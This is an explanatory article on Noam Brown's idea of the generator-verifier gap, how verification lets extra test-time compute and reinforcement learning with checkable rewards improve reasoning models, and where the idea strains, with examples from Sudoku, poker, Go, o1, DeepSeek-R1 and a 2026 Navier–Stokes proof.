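# Noam Brown on the generator-verifier gap and where reasoning models improve

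## What the generator-verifier gap is

The generator-verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a correct solution to a problem and recognising one. The generator produces candidate solutions, and the verifier judges them. In current AI research, the generator is usually a language model. Sudoku has a wide gap because filling in the grid can take an hour, while checking it takes a minute. Researchers use the idea to explain why language models that work through a problem at length have improved faster at some tasks than at others.

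Noam Brown of OpenAI has put forward that explanation since 2024, and he came to it from research on games. He co-created Libratus and Pluribus, the first programs to beat top players at two-player and multiplayer no-limit poker, and led the research on Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level. At OpenAI he helped create o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher score, called the reward. In a May 2024 lecture at the University of Washington, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, Brown (2024) credited search and planning with a key role in the successes at poker, Go and Diplomacy. The abstract points to wider uses in machine learning but doesn't mention a gap, and the university announced that it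 would neither stream nor record the talk.

### Brown's definition

The term appears in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from October 2024, the month after OpenAI released o1. Asked what reasoning is, Brown said that some problems benefit from longer thought and others don't. Someone with unlimited time can solve a Sudoku by trying possibilities until one works, but thinking longer won't help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan. He suggested calling this the "generator verifier gap" and placed all problems on a spectrum from those like Sudoku, which are much easier to verify than to solve, to those like naming the capital of Bhutan, where verifying an answer is as hard as producing one. He added that other people in AI define reasoning differently, and he did not claim that his definition was the canonical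 one.

A Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. A checker looks for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and confirms that the printed clues are unchanged. A solver with 50 blank cells faces 9^50 ways of filling them, about 5 × 10^47. A clever method avoids trying them all, but it still has to find the right grid among them.

Brown's definition combines two descriptions: problems that reward longer thought, and problems whose solutions are easier to recognise than to find. Anyone who uses the gap to predict where reasoning models will improve is using the second description to predict the first, so it matters whether both cover the same problems.

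### The argument in steps

Brown did not lay out his reasoning as a formal argument, but his remarks support this one:

1. Tasks differ in how much easier it is to check a solution than to produce one.
2. Where checking is easier, a system can turn extra attempts into better answers, by making many and keeping one that passes.
3. The same check can supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

So reasoning models should gain most on tasks where checking is much easier than producing.

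The extra attempts use test-time compute, which is the computing used to answer a question rather than to train the model. The simplest method is best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one that a verifier rates highest. Majority vote returns the most common answer, using agreement among the samples in place of a verifier. Brown (2026) classifies it as verification in *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford lecture. A reasoning model can also try, reject and retry within a single chain of thought, the intermediate text that it writes before its answer. A verifiable reward is convenient for the training step because an automatic check can compute it, for example by comparing the answer with a known one or running software tests.

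Brown returned to the role of recognition in a May 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*. The interviewer, Francois Chaubard, objected that a model trained only on examples of bubble sort, a slow way of putting a list in order, would never reason its way to the much faster merge sort. Brown agreed that it probably would not, but replied that if the generator has any chance of producing merge sort, the discovery is easy to notice because the list is sorted far sooner. He also accepted that blind trial and error takes an absurdly long time. Broad pre-training helps by concentrating the attempts on promising directions, so the quality of the base model (the language model before any reinforcement learning on reasoning) matters to the argument, even though it isn't stated in any of the steps.

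The argument implies that tasks with an easy check gain more, but tasks without one may still gain something. Thinking longer could help in ways other than selecting among attempts, and a slow or fallible judge can still supply a reward, though that reward takes more resources to produce and is noisier. In Latent Space's June 2025 interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown rejects the claim that tasks without an easy check gain nothing, and offers OpenAI's report-writing tool Deep Research as a counterexample.

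### Who or what does the checking

How easy an answer is to check depends on who or what is checking it. A person or a model may recognise a good answer, or a program may grade it automatically, and an answer that is easy for one of them to check may be hard for another. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. Grading the site automatically would take a good deal of further work.

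In competition mathematics, the size of the gap depends on whether the verifier has the answer key. With the key, a program can mark a final answer instantly. Kim points out in *rethinking verifiability* that without it, checking an answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. Wei treats this as an opportunity, because someone who prepares an answer key or a thorough set of software tests in advance widens the gap for everyone who checks afterwards. The gap can therefore be wide during training, when the developers have the key, and narrow when a user asks a new question that nobody has the answer to.

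A check that is easy for a program may still be hard for a language model. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (2024) tested language models on judging course timetables. The models struggled to tell whether a timetable respected limits on time and room capacity, which a short program can check.

The distinction is still relevant, although the models in *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* are long out of date. Results from harder mathematics are more encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions, and their judgments were compared with those of human annotators. On nearly all problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly.

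That comparison makes the verifier look slightly better than it is. A model that approved every step would score the same as its solving rate, so a higher score does show some ability to tell right steps from wrong ones. But where more than half the steps are wrong, a model could beat its solving rate by rejecting everything. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) guards against this by subtracting the score a model would get from always approving or always rejecting, whichever is higher. If a tenth of the candidates are wrong, a verifier has to be right more than 90% of the time to score above zero.

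### Four things the gap is easily confused with

A task's difficulty doesn't determine the size of its gap. Adding two 900-digit numbers by hand is laborious, but Wei uses it as an example of near-symmetry because checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. An easy Sudoku takes less work but has a wider gap. Verifying can also be harder than generating. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

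P versus NP is more closely related to the gap. It is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) connects the two by arguing that anyone with a verifier also has a generator, since they can propose candidates and test each in turn, so the gap lies in how much work the search takes. Brown made a similar point about mathematics in the Sequoia interview, saying that with unlimited time, one could write a theorem in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs, and try every possible proof until one worked.

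But P versus NP is about how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows with problem size, when answers can be checked exactly and mechanically. It does not apply to a single nine-by-nine grid, a particular model, or a reader's judgement of an essay. NP also contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so it is poor evidence that checking is easier in general. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this computational gap from a factual one, as when a person recognises a name they could not recall, and an aesthetic one, as when a reader recognises great prose they could not write.

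Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution takes seconds to check, many solutions can be checked at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. None of these properties concerns how hard the task is to solve. Long addition, for example, has the first four but almost no gap. Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has gone on to solve them. But he also remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison.

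Finally, there is a quantity that researchers measure under nearly the same name. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here J(f) is the average score of the generator's answers, û_g is the verifier's rating of each answer, and w turns that rating into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is one for answers that pass and zero for the rest. The gap is how much the average score improves after this weighting. In the paper's example, a model gives five answers to a sum about babysitting wages, and three are right, for an accuracy of 60%. The verifier passes three answers, two of them right. Accuracy rises to 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points, even though the verifier rejected one right answer and passed a wrong one.

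Song and colleagues tested base models on mathematics problems, sampling 128 answers to each. Their main finding was that, with some verification methods, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computing used in pre-training. The relative gap is the improvement on each problem divided by the room left for improvement. With nearly all methods, the smallest models showed no positive gap, although they got some problems right.

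This measure depends on the pair of models as well as on the task. In one set of tests, a verifier with 72 billion parameters raised the accuracy of a half-billion-parameter generator by 24.9 points and its own accuracy by 2.4. The measured gap can shrink to nothing as the solver improves, even on a task like Sudoku, where checking an answer remains much easier than finding one.

### Cases that strain the definition

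Long multiplication is easier step by step than all at once in your head. To multiply 47 by 86, you can write down 282 and 3,760, then add them to get 4,042. The obvious way to check the answer is to repeat the calculation. There are quicker partial checks, such as casting out nines, which compares remainders after division by nine, but it would also accept the wrong answer 4,402. Wei's 900-digit sum is a clearer example of a problem that is about as hard to check as to solve, since any complete check has to read every digit and adding takes little more work than that. In both problems, the written steps help because each builds on the last. Liu, in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a student's notes on Brown's Stanford lecture, distinguishes this serial computation, which adds depth, from parallel computation, which produces many attempts. Only parallel computation needs a verifier to choose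 among the results.

Poker is also hard to fit to the definition. Search during play made Brown's programs much stronger, but the outcome of one hand barely shows whether a decision was good, because a sound bet can lose to a lucky card. According to Brown's slides, an earlier program, Claudico, lost to four professionals in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands, the big blind being a forced opening bet. That is less than a tenth of a big blind per hand, while a single hand can swing by dozens, and the match ran to 80,000 hands. *AI for Imperfect-Information Games* gives the length of Libratus's winning match as 120,000 hands. The program's own calculation of what each action is worth on average could count as a verifier, but that calculation is the search itself, so it is hardly a quick check on the result.

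Later research weakens even the Bhutan example. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models mostly simple factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models reached correct answers that they almost never produced without it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that leading models had stored 95–98% of a set of facts from Wikipedia but could not recall 25–33% without thinking. Across the models they tested, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly available. Brown is right that thinking cannot recover a fact the model never stored. But his later version of the example, in which a model without web access either knows a person's date of birth or doesn't, leaves out facts that the model has stored but cannot immediately retrieve.

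Part of this fits the generator-verifier gap. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could consistently verify a fact before they could state it, so a half-learned fact sits nearer the middle of Brown's spectrum than the end. But the gap doesn't explain why one model's accuracy on a test still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% when Gekhman and colleagues replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated over and over. That text contained no candidate answers to check, so the extra computation helped by itself, though less than real reasoning did.

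A problem can also have a large generator-verifier gap without reasoning being any help. A six-digit phone passcode is easy to check and hard to guess, but thinking longer won't find it without the phone, because the model needs access to the verifier while it thinks. A model can also be too weak to benefit from reasoning. Brown told Latent Space that a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without improving, and that reasoning training on top of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have achieved almost nothing.

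The tasks that benefit from longer thinking therefore overlap with those that are easier to check than to solve, and puzzles, much of mathematics and much of programming are in both groups. A wide gap is a good reason to expect longer thinking to help a capable model that can use the check, but a narrow gap is only weak evidence that it won't. Brown's position by May 2026 was compatible with this. When Chaubard summed up his view of AI as next-token prediction plus the generator-verifier gap, Brown said the summary was incomplete and added inference compute, the ability to do better by thinking for longer.

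## How an easy check makes longer thinking pay

### Search in poker and Go

Brown's confidence in inference compute dates from his work on poker. In his Stanford slides, he describes an annual contest between poker programs that had become a race to build bigger models. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested what a program gains by also computing during the hand.

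Their program starts from a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game that sorts similar hands into buckets and plays every hand in a bucket the same way. When play reaches a particular situation, the program solves the rest of that hand again in finer detail. Brown and Sandholm scored each strategy by its exploitability, meaning how much worse it does against a perfect opponent than an optimal strategy would, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. These are the results for the larger of two cut-down versions of flop hold'em, where lower is better:

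| Buckets in the blueprint | Blueprint alone | With search that trusts the blueprint | With the best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 49.1 |
| 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 8.8 |

With the best search method, the coarsest blueprint performs almost as well as the finest one does without search, though the finest has 150 times as many buckets. In another cut-down game, where the search starts one card later, a 200-bucket blueprint with search scored 113.3 and a 20,000-bucket blueprint without it scored 345.5. The benefit of search varies with the game, the blueprint and the search method, so the poker results don't support the single ratio between thinking time and model size that retellings of Brown's work often quote. Latent Space's notes put that ratio at 1,000 to 10,000.

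In one cell of the table, search made the program almost ten times worse. Brown and Sandholm explain how this can happen with a coin game. Player 1 sees how a coin landed and can either sell it or play. If they play, player 2 has to guess the side. Suppose that in the blueprint, player 1 plays three-quarters of heads and half of tails. Then 60% of the coins in play are heads, and a search based on this figure will guess heads every time. An opponent who notices can play only with tails and always win. The best method in the table avoids this by accounting for what the opponent could have earned elsewhere in the game.

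Libratus used these techniques in 2017 and beat four top professionals by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Two years earlier, Claudico had lost by 91 thousandths. Libratus also had a new blueprint, so the table is better evidence for search than the match.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search follows possible continuations, favouring moves that the network gives a high probability and moves that have led to good positions so far. Without search, playing the move with the highest probability gave an Elo rating of 3,055, below the 3,739 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Lee Sedol. With search and five seconds per move, the rating was 5,185.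 A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, so a 2,130-point lead over the version without search means winning practically all of them.

Much of the bare network's strength also came from search. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations for each move, and the network was adjusted towards the moves that the search selected. The 2,130 points therefore measure only what search adds during a match.

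Neither game offers a check like Sudoku's. A program can score a finished game of Go exactly, but in the middle of a game the search has to rely on the network's own estimates of positions several moves ahead. Those estimates can be wrong, but search still helped enormously because, taken together, they were better than the network's immediate choice of move. Search can therefore help without an easy and exact check, although a misleading check can do harm, as the 396.8 in the poker table shows.

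### What repeated attempts can buy

Best-of-N can work only if at least one attempt is right. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N is right is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 228. With a perfect verifier, these are also the chances of returning a correct answer, because the verifier picks one out whenever there is one.

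A slightly flawed verifier captures far less. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts, it will accept on average two right answers and 4.9 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%.

Drawing 1,000 attempts produces more accepted answers, but the same share of them are right, so a system that returns one at random is still right 29% of the time. For that to reach 90%, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 440 wrong answers. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in 1,000 is right, just 2% of accepted answers are right if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong ones.

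Real verifiers also reject some right answers. If a verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right becomes pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). The verifier in Song and colleagues' babysitting example accepted two of three right answers and one of two wrong ones. On a problem the model solves 2% of the time, a verifier with those error rates would raise accuracy only to 2.6%.

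A verifier's error rates also depend on whose answers it judges. When a model checks answers, it may well overlook the same mistakes it makes when solving problems. That could be one reason the 72-billion-parameter verifier in Song and colleagues' tests helped a tiny generator ten times as much as it helped itself. But the larger model was also right more often to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

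Majority vote works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of samples give the right answer and no wrong answer exceeds 20%, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer accounts for 35% of samples, a large vote will almost always be wrong, and adding samples makes the error more certain. On the problem that the model solves 2% of the time, a vote would succeed only if each wrong answer appeared in less than 2% of samples.

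Brown's slides give the example of Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics. Voting raised its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 samples. This is expected, because a few dozen samples usually reveal the model's most common answer, after which the vote rarely changes. That answer was still wrong on about half of the problems.

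The time a check takes also limits the number of attempts. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. According to Begin Proof's *Noam Brown*, a podcast interview, a team of outside mathematicians needed a week to verify the construction. A week is short compared with how long the conjecture had stood, so the generator-verifier gap was wide. But if a system relied on that team to pick the best of 100 candidates, the checking would take almost two years.

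### Why one long chain is more efficient

Brown's slides describe best-of-N and majority vote as faster than a single chain of thought but less efficient in their use of compute. In a September 2026 podcast interview, *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he said they are less efficient because a model thinking at length can build on what it has already found as it works through cases and rules out possibilities. When several agents divide the work, no single one has all of that context.

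In a chain of thought, a model can check a step by substituting a number or trying a small case. If the result doesn't fit, it can go back to the last step that held up and try something else. The failed attempt stays in the text, so the model can avoid repeating it. When a model generates 100 separate samples, it can't see the failed attempts from the others, so it can make the same mistake in all of them.

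A simplified calculation shows how much work this can save. Take a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right 68% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.68^10, which is again about 2%. With independent attempts, the model would need 47 tries on average, or about 470 steps. A model that spots each bad step immediately and redoes only that one needs about 1.5 tries per step, or 15 steps in total, plus the work of checking.

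Checking each step also makes errors in the check less damaging. If the model accepts 5% of its wrong steps, each accepted step is still right 97.7% of the time, and all ten are right 79% of the time. With the same error rate for checks on finished answers, only 29% of accepted answers were right. This is because most individual steps are right before checking, while nearly all finished answers are wrong.

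The calculation assumes that a model can judge a single step as reliably as a whole answer, and that it can do so immediately. The *Hard2Verify* results on models judging their own steps give some support for the first assumption. The second does not always hold, because some mistakes only show up as a contradiction many steps later, when the model has more work to discard.

A single chain of thought can take a long time. According to Brown's slides, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's gold-medal model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Adding agents shortens the wait but costs more. In a Chinese translation of the Patel interview published by 许, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown says that on some benchmarks four agents finished in half the time for twice the price, while sixteen were somewhat less efficient. He considers mathematics fairly easy to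 divide up and web research easier still, but suspects that 10,000 agents would be little help in writing a novel.

### What the generator has to bring

All of these methods depend on p being large enough. Brown's exchange with Chaubard about merge sort covers the case where p is tiny. In the Transcript Desk interview, Brown said that a model trained only on bubble sort would probably be stuck with it, which is why pre-training data has to be diverse enough for the model to explore.

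Brown compared stumbling on merge sort to the discovery of fire. People may have banged rocks together for a long time, perhaps without looking for anything, but they would certainly have noticed once they started a fire.

Merge sort would be as easy to notice only if the check measured speed as well as whether the list ends up sorted. Bubble sort already sorts the list correctly, so checking only for that wouldn't lead a system to keep merge sort even if it found it. A program can easily measure speed, since sorting 1,000 items takes about 500,000 comparisons with bubble sort and about 10,000 with merge sort.

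Brown replied to Chaubard that any non-zero chance of producing merge sort would do, but such a chance can be far too small to be useful. Suppose that writing merge sort takes 50 tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each token right, it will write the whole program about once in 10^50 attempts. If the chance is nine in ten, it will succeed about once in 200. Pre-training on human-written programs raises those odds.

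AlphaGo Zero started from random play and succeeded without using human games. But Brown told Chaubard that the same approach had not worked well in the video game StarCraft, and he agreed that the large number of possible actions was probably the reason. He thought that enough reinforcement learning could work without human data in principle, but not in practice.

The same arithmetic is behind Brown's claim that thinking longer would have done almost nothing for GPT-2. If a weaker model solves a problem on 0.02% of attempts instead of 2%, it needs about 10,000 attempts to have the same 87% chance of solving it. It is also likely to be a worse verifier. Song and colleagues found that their smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. It is less clear how strong a model must be for longer thinking to help. Latent Space suggests in its notes that o1 could not have been built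 on GPT-3 and needed GPT-4 first, but adds that nobody has tested this.

Recalling a fact without web access can fail for either reason. If a model knows only the decade of someone's birth, there are about 3,650 possible dates. It could list them all but would have no way to tell which was right. Brown says thinking might still produce an educated guess. He expects it to help more in GeoGuessr, a game about working out where a photo was taken, perhaps because the model can compare each guess with the road signs and plants in the picture.

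The experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Calderon and colleagues showed that thinking recovers many facts that a model has stored but can't immediately produce. Thinking therefore raises p itself, which is a different benefit from choosing well among many attempts.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest test of these ideas so far was in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. An OpenAI system proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force applied to it.

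OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems, showed them that result, and used OpenAI's Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. They switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on this problem used about 130 billion tokens and ended 88 hours after the first agents started.

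The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages, and people decided which problem to concentrate on and which ideas to share, so this was far from simply taking the best of 10,000 separate attempts. The automatic check came only after the 88 hours, when GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. During those 88 hours, the agents and staff probably had to judge most partial ideas without a formal proof to check.

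Few groups could afford to repeat this. Brown called it a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* but added that the cost of running AI tends to fall. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same rate.

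Brown gave less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents, according to 许's translation. He mainly credited a very strong general model that can work for a long time. Part of that strength may have come from other people's work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and the two had entered drafts into Codex. Buckmaster said he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those drafts and got no answer. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

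Brown's 10% is a judgement, since OpenAI hasn't tried the problem with a single agent. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours do as much work as one agent would in about 100 years. Even if a single agent with all the context were ten times as efficient, it would need a decade. Brown may be right that the model's strength made the proof possible, but finishing it within a week depended on running thousands of agents at once.

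## How training on checkable answers shaped what models do well

The third step in Brown's argument is that the check used to pick out a good answer can also supply the reward during training. His Stanford slides illustrate this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train it.

### One training update

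In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 answers to each question. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then turns each score r into an advantage A:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 scores. If four answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

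Comparing answers within a group adjusts for difficulty. If only one of 16 answers is right, it gets +3.87, but if 15 are right, each gets +0.26. If none or all are right, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. DeepSeek also rewarded answers for following the required format, but this reward cancels out when all 16 comply.

The reward depends only on the final answer, while the useful work is spread over thousands of tokens, a difficulty Liu mentions in the notes on Brown's lecture. Every token in a right answer gets the same +1.73, even those in a wrong turn that the model later corrected. Training needs many answers before it reinforces the habits that tend to produce right answers more than it reinforces others.

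DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these updates, each on 32 questions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly reviewed its steps and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correctness and format. The model remained weak at writing and at open-domain question answering, which covers any subject. DeepSeek attributed this to the narrow focus of the training.

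### What o1 gained

OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained o1 in the same way. Its announcement of the model, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), mentions a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm and shows that accuracy rose with more training and more thinking time, but does not specify the algorithm, the training tasks or the rewards. OpenAI's *o1 system card* lists reasoning data, scientific literature and private datasets from partners among the training material. When the host of the Sequoia Capital interview asked whether the method was the same for tasks that are easy and hard to verify, Brown's colleague Hunter Lightman talked about learning from how people used the model, but did not say whether it was.

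Brown said that problems in science and mathematics tend to be hard reasoning problems, the kind that are easier to verify than to solve, and he thought this was "a big factor" in why o1 did so well in those subjects. Asked what it would take for o1 to become great at the humanities, he said only that OpenAI was curious to see what people used it for, and that there was more work to do to make it generally useful.

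OpenAI's results fit his explanation in outline. These are the scores, in per cent, for o1 and for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o, each with one attempt per question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 72% |
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 20% |
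| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0 | 90.8 | 23% |

On the programming site Codeforces, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, where GPT-4o had reached the 11th.

The three GPQA rows are harder to explain. All of the questions have an answer key, so a program can grade biology as easily as physics, yet o1 removed four times as large a share of the errors in physics. The biology set is small, but chemistry also lagged well behind physics. A likely reason is that physics questions involve more calculation, which a model can check as it works, while biology questions depend more on knowing facts. If so, the gains depended on how well the model could check its own work, and having an answer key was not enough.

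OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra programming training and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points under that limit and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions. The model could already write many of the right programs, but OpenAI's selection method, which used test cases and a learned scoring function, often failed to pick them out.

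The results for writing were worse. OpenAI showed people anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, and asked which they preferred. The participants strongly favoured o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. They preferred GPT-4o for personal writing, according to the news report *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*.

Aidan McLaughlin drew a stronger conclusion in his November 2024 essay *The Problem with Reasoners*. He argued that models like o1 "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training" because reinforcement learning needs clear and frequent rewards, which most subjects don't offer. He pointed out that o1-preview was no better than GPT-4o at editing text, though it cost six times as much. He also asked DeepSeek's r1 and an ordinary model to think through a haiku, and could not tell from the reasoning which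 was which.

One haiku is weak evidence, and McLaughlin acknowledged that his account of o1's training was a guess. He also found o1-preview very good at unfamiliar tasks and attributed this to its size, though OpenAI had not published that either. His complaint that o1 rarely used more than about 10,000 tokens to reason is now out of date, since OpenAI's agents used 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem.

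Ai2, an American research institute, measured generalisation more directly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points on familiar types of problem and by 19 points on somewhat harder versions, but the gains levelled off as the problems became more complex. The harder problems were still of the same types, so the results don't show whether training on mathematics improves a model's essay writing.

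### Grading attempts or copying solutions

A developer with no automatic check could collect worked solutions and train a model to imitate them. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues proved in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) that under certain conditions this is worse than training with a verifier.

They gave one method n correct expert solutions to copy and the other n of the base model's own attempts, each with a grade. The model can spend up to H tokens on a problem and earns a point for every token from the moment it reaches the solution, so it scores more by finishing early. They compared each method with the best expert that stays reasonably close to the base model. In the worst case, copying falls short of that expert by an amount that grows at least as fast as H/√n. Training on grades falls short by an amount that grows no faster than H/n. If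 n increases in proportion to H, the shortfall from copying grows at least as fast as √H, while the shortfall from training on grades stays about the same.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the base model's solutions must vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer. A model trained to copy them learns the rambling solutions along with the direct ones, whereas training on grades favours the direct ones. Second, the base model must have a fair chance of producing attempts clearly better than its average, or there is nothing for training on grades to reinforce. Setlur and colleagues found that the base models they examined met both conditions. In a toy problem where they made the base model's solutions much more alike, copying worked better, mainly because their learned verifier had become less accurate.

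The proof is a good argument for training with a check. But it doesn't require checking to be easier than generating, so it doesn't show that a wider generator-verifier gap makes the training work better.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers agree that training with verifiable rewards makes models answer correctly more often, but they disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve problems that the base model could not.

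The main sceptical study is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared how base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and versions trained by reinforcement learning performed on mathematics, code and questions about images. Its measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In another test, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved at the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

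With that many attempts, some right answers could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of seven hard AIME problems the base model got right, five had at least one attempt with valid reasoning, and one was unclear. The sample was small, but luck explains little of the result.

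In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on a task designed to be unfamiliar. They adapted Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns they carry, into a new programming language that no model could have seen. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every attempt scored zero, leaving no differences in score to learn from.

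Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Progress soon stalled again, with almost no complete solutions, but the model had improved enough to succeed occasionally. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then climbed to nearly 100%. In related experiments on simulating bouncing balls, trained models did fairly well on harder problems and new combinations of skills, but poorly on problems that needed a different approach.

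A model that fails all 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles could still have an average success rate of up to about one in 4,000. But training that raises that rate to nearly 100% achieves what few users could have achieved by sampling.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests why both studies could be right. The researchers tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early on, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. Much of the training used problems the model could already solve sometimes. If one attempt in eight succeeds, 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success, and more practice only narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and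 twentieth pass through the training data, accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, it overtook the base model at 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks. Their method scores every wrong answer −1, so the model can still learn to avoid its usual mistakes. GRPO would have provided no training signal on those problems, because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group.

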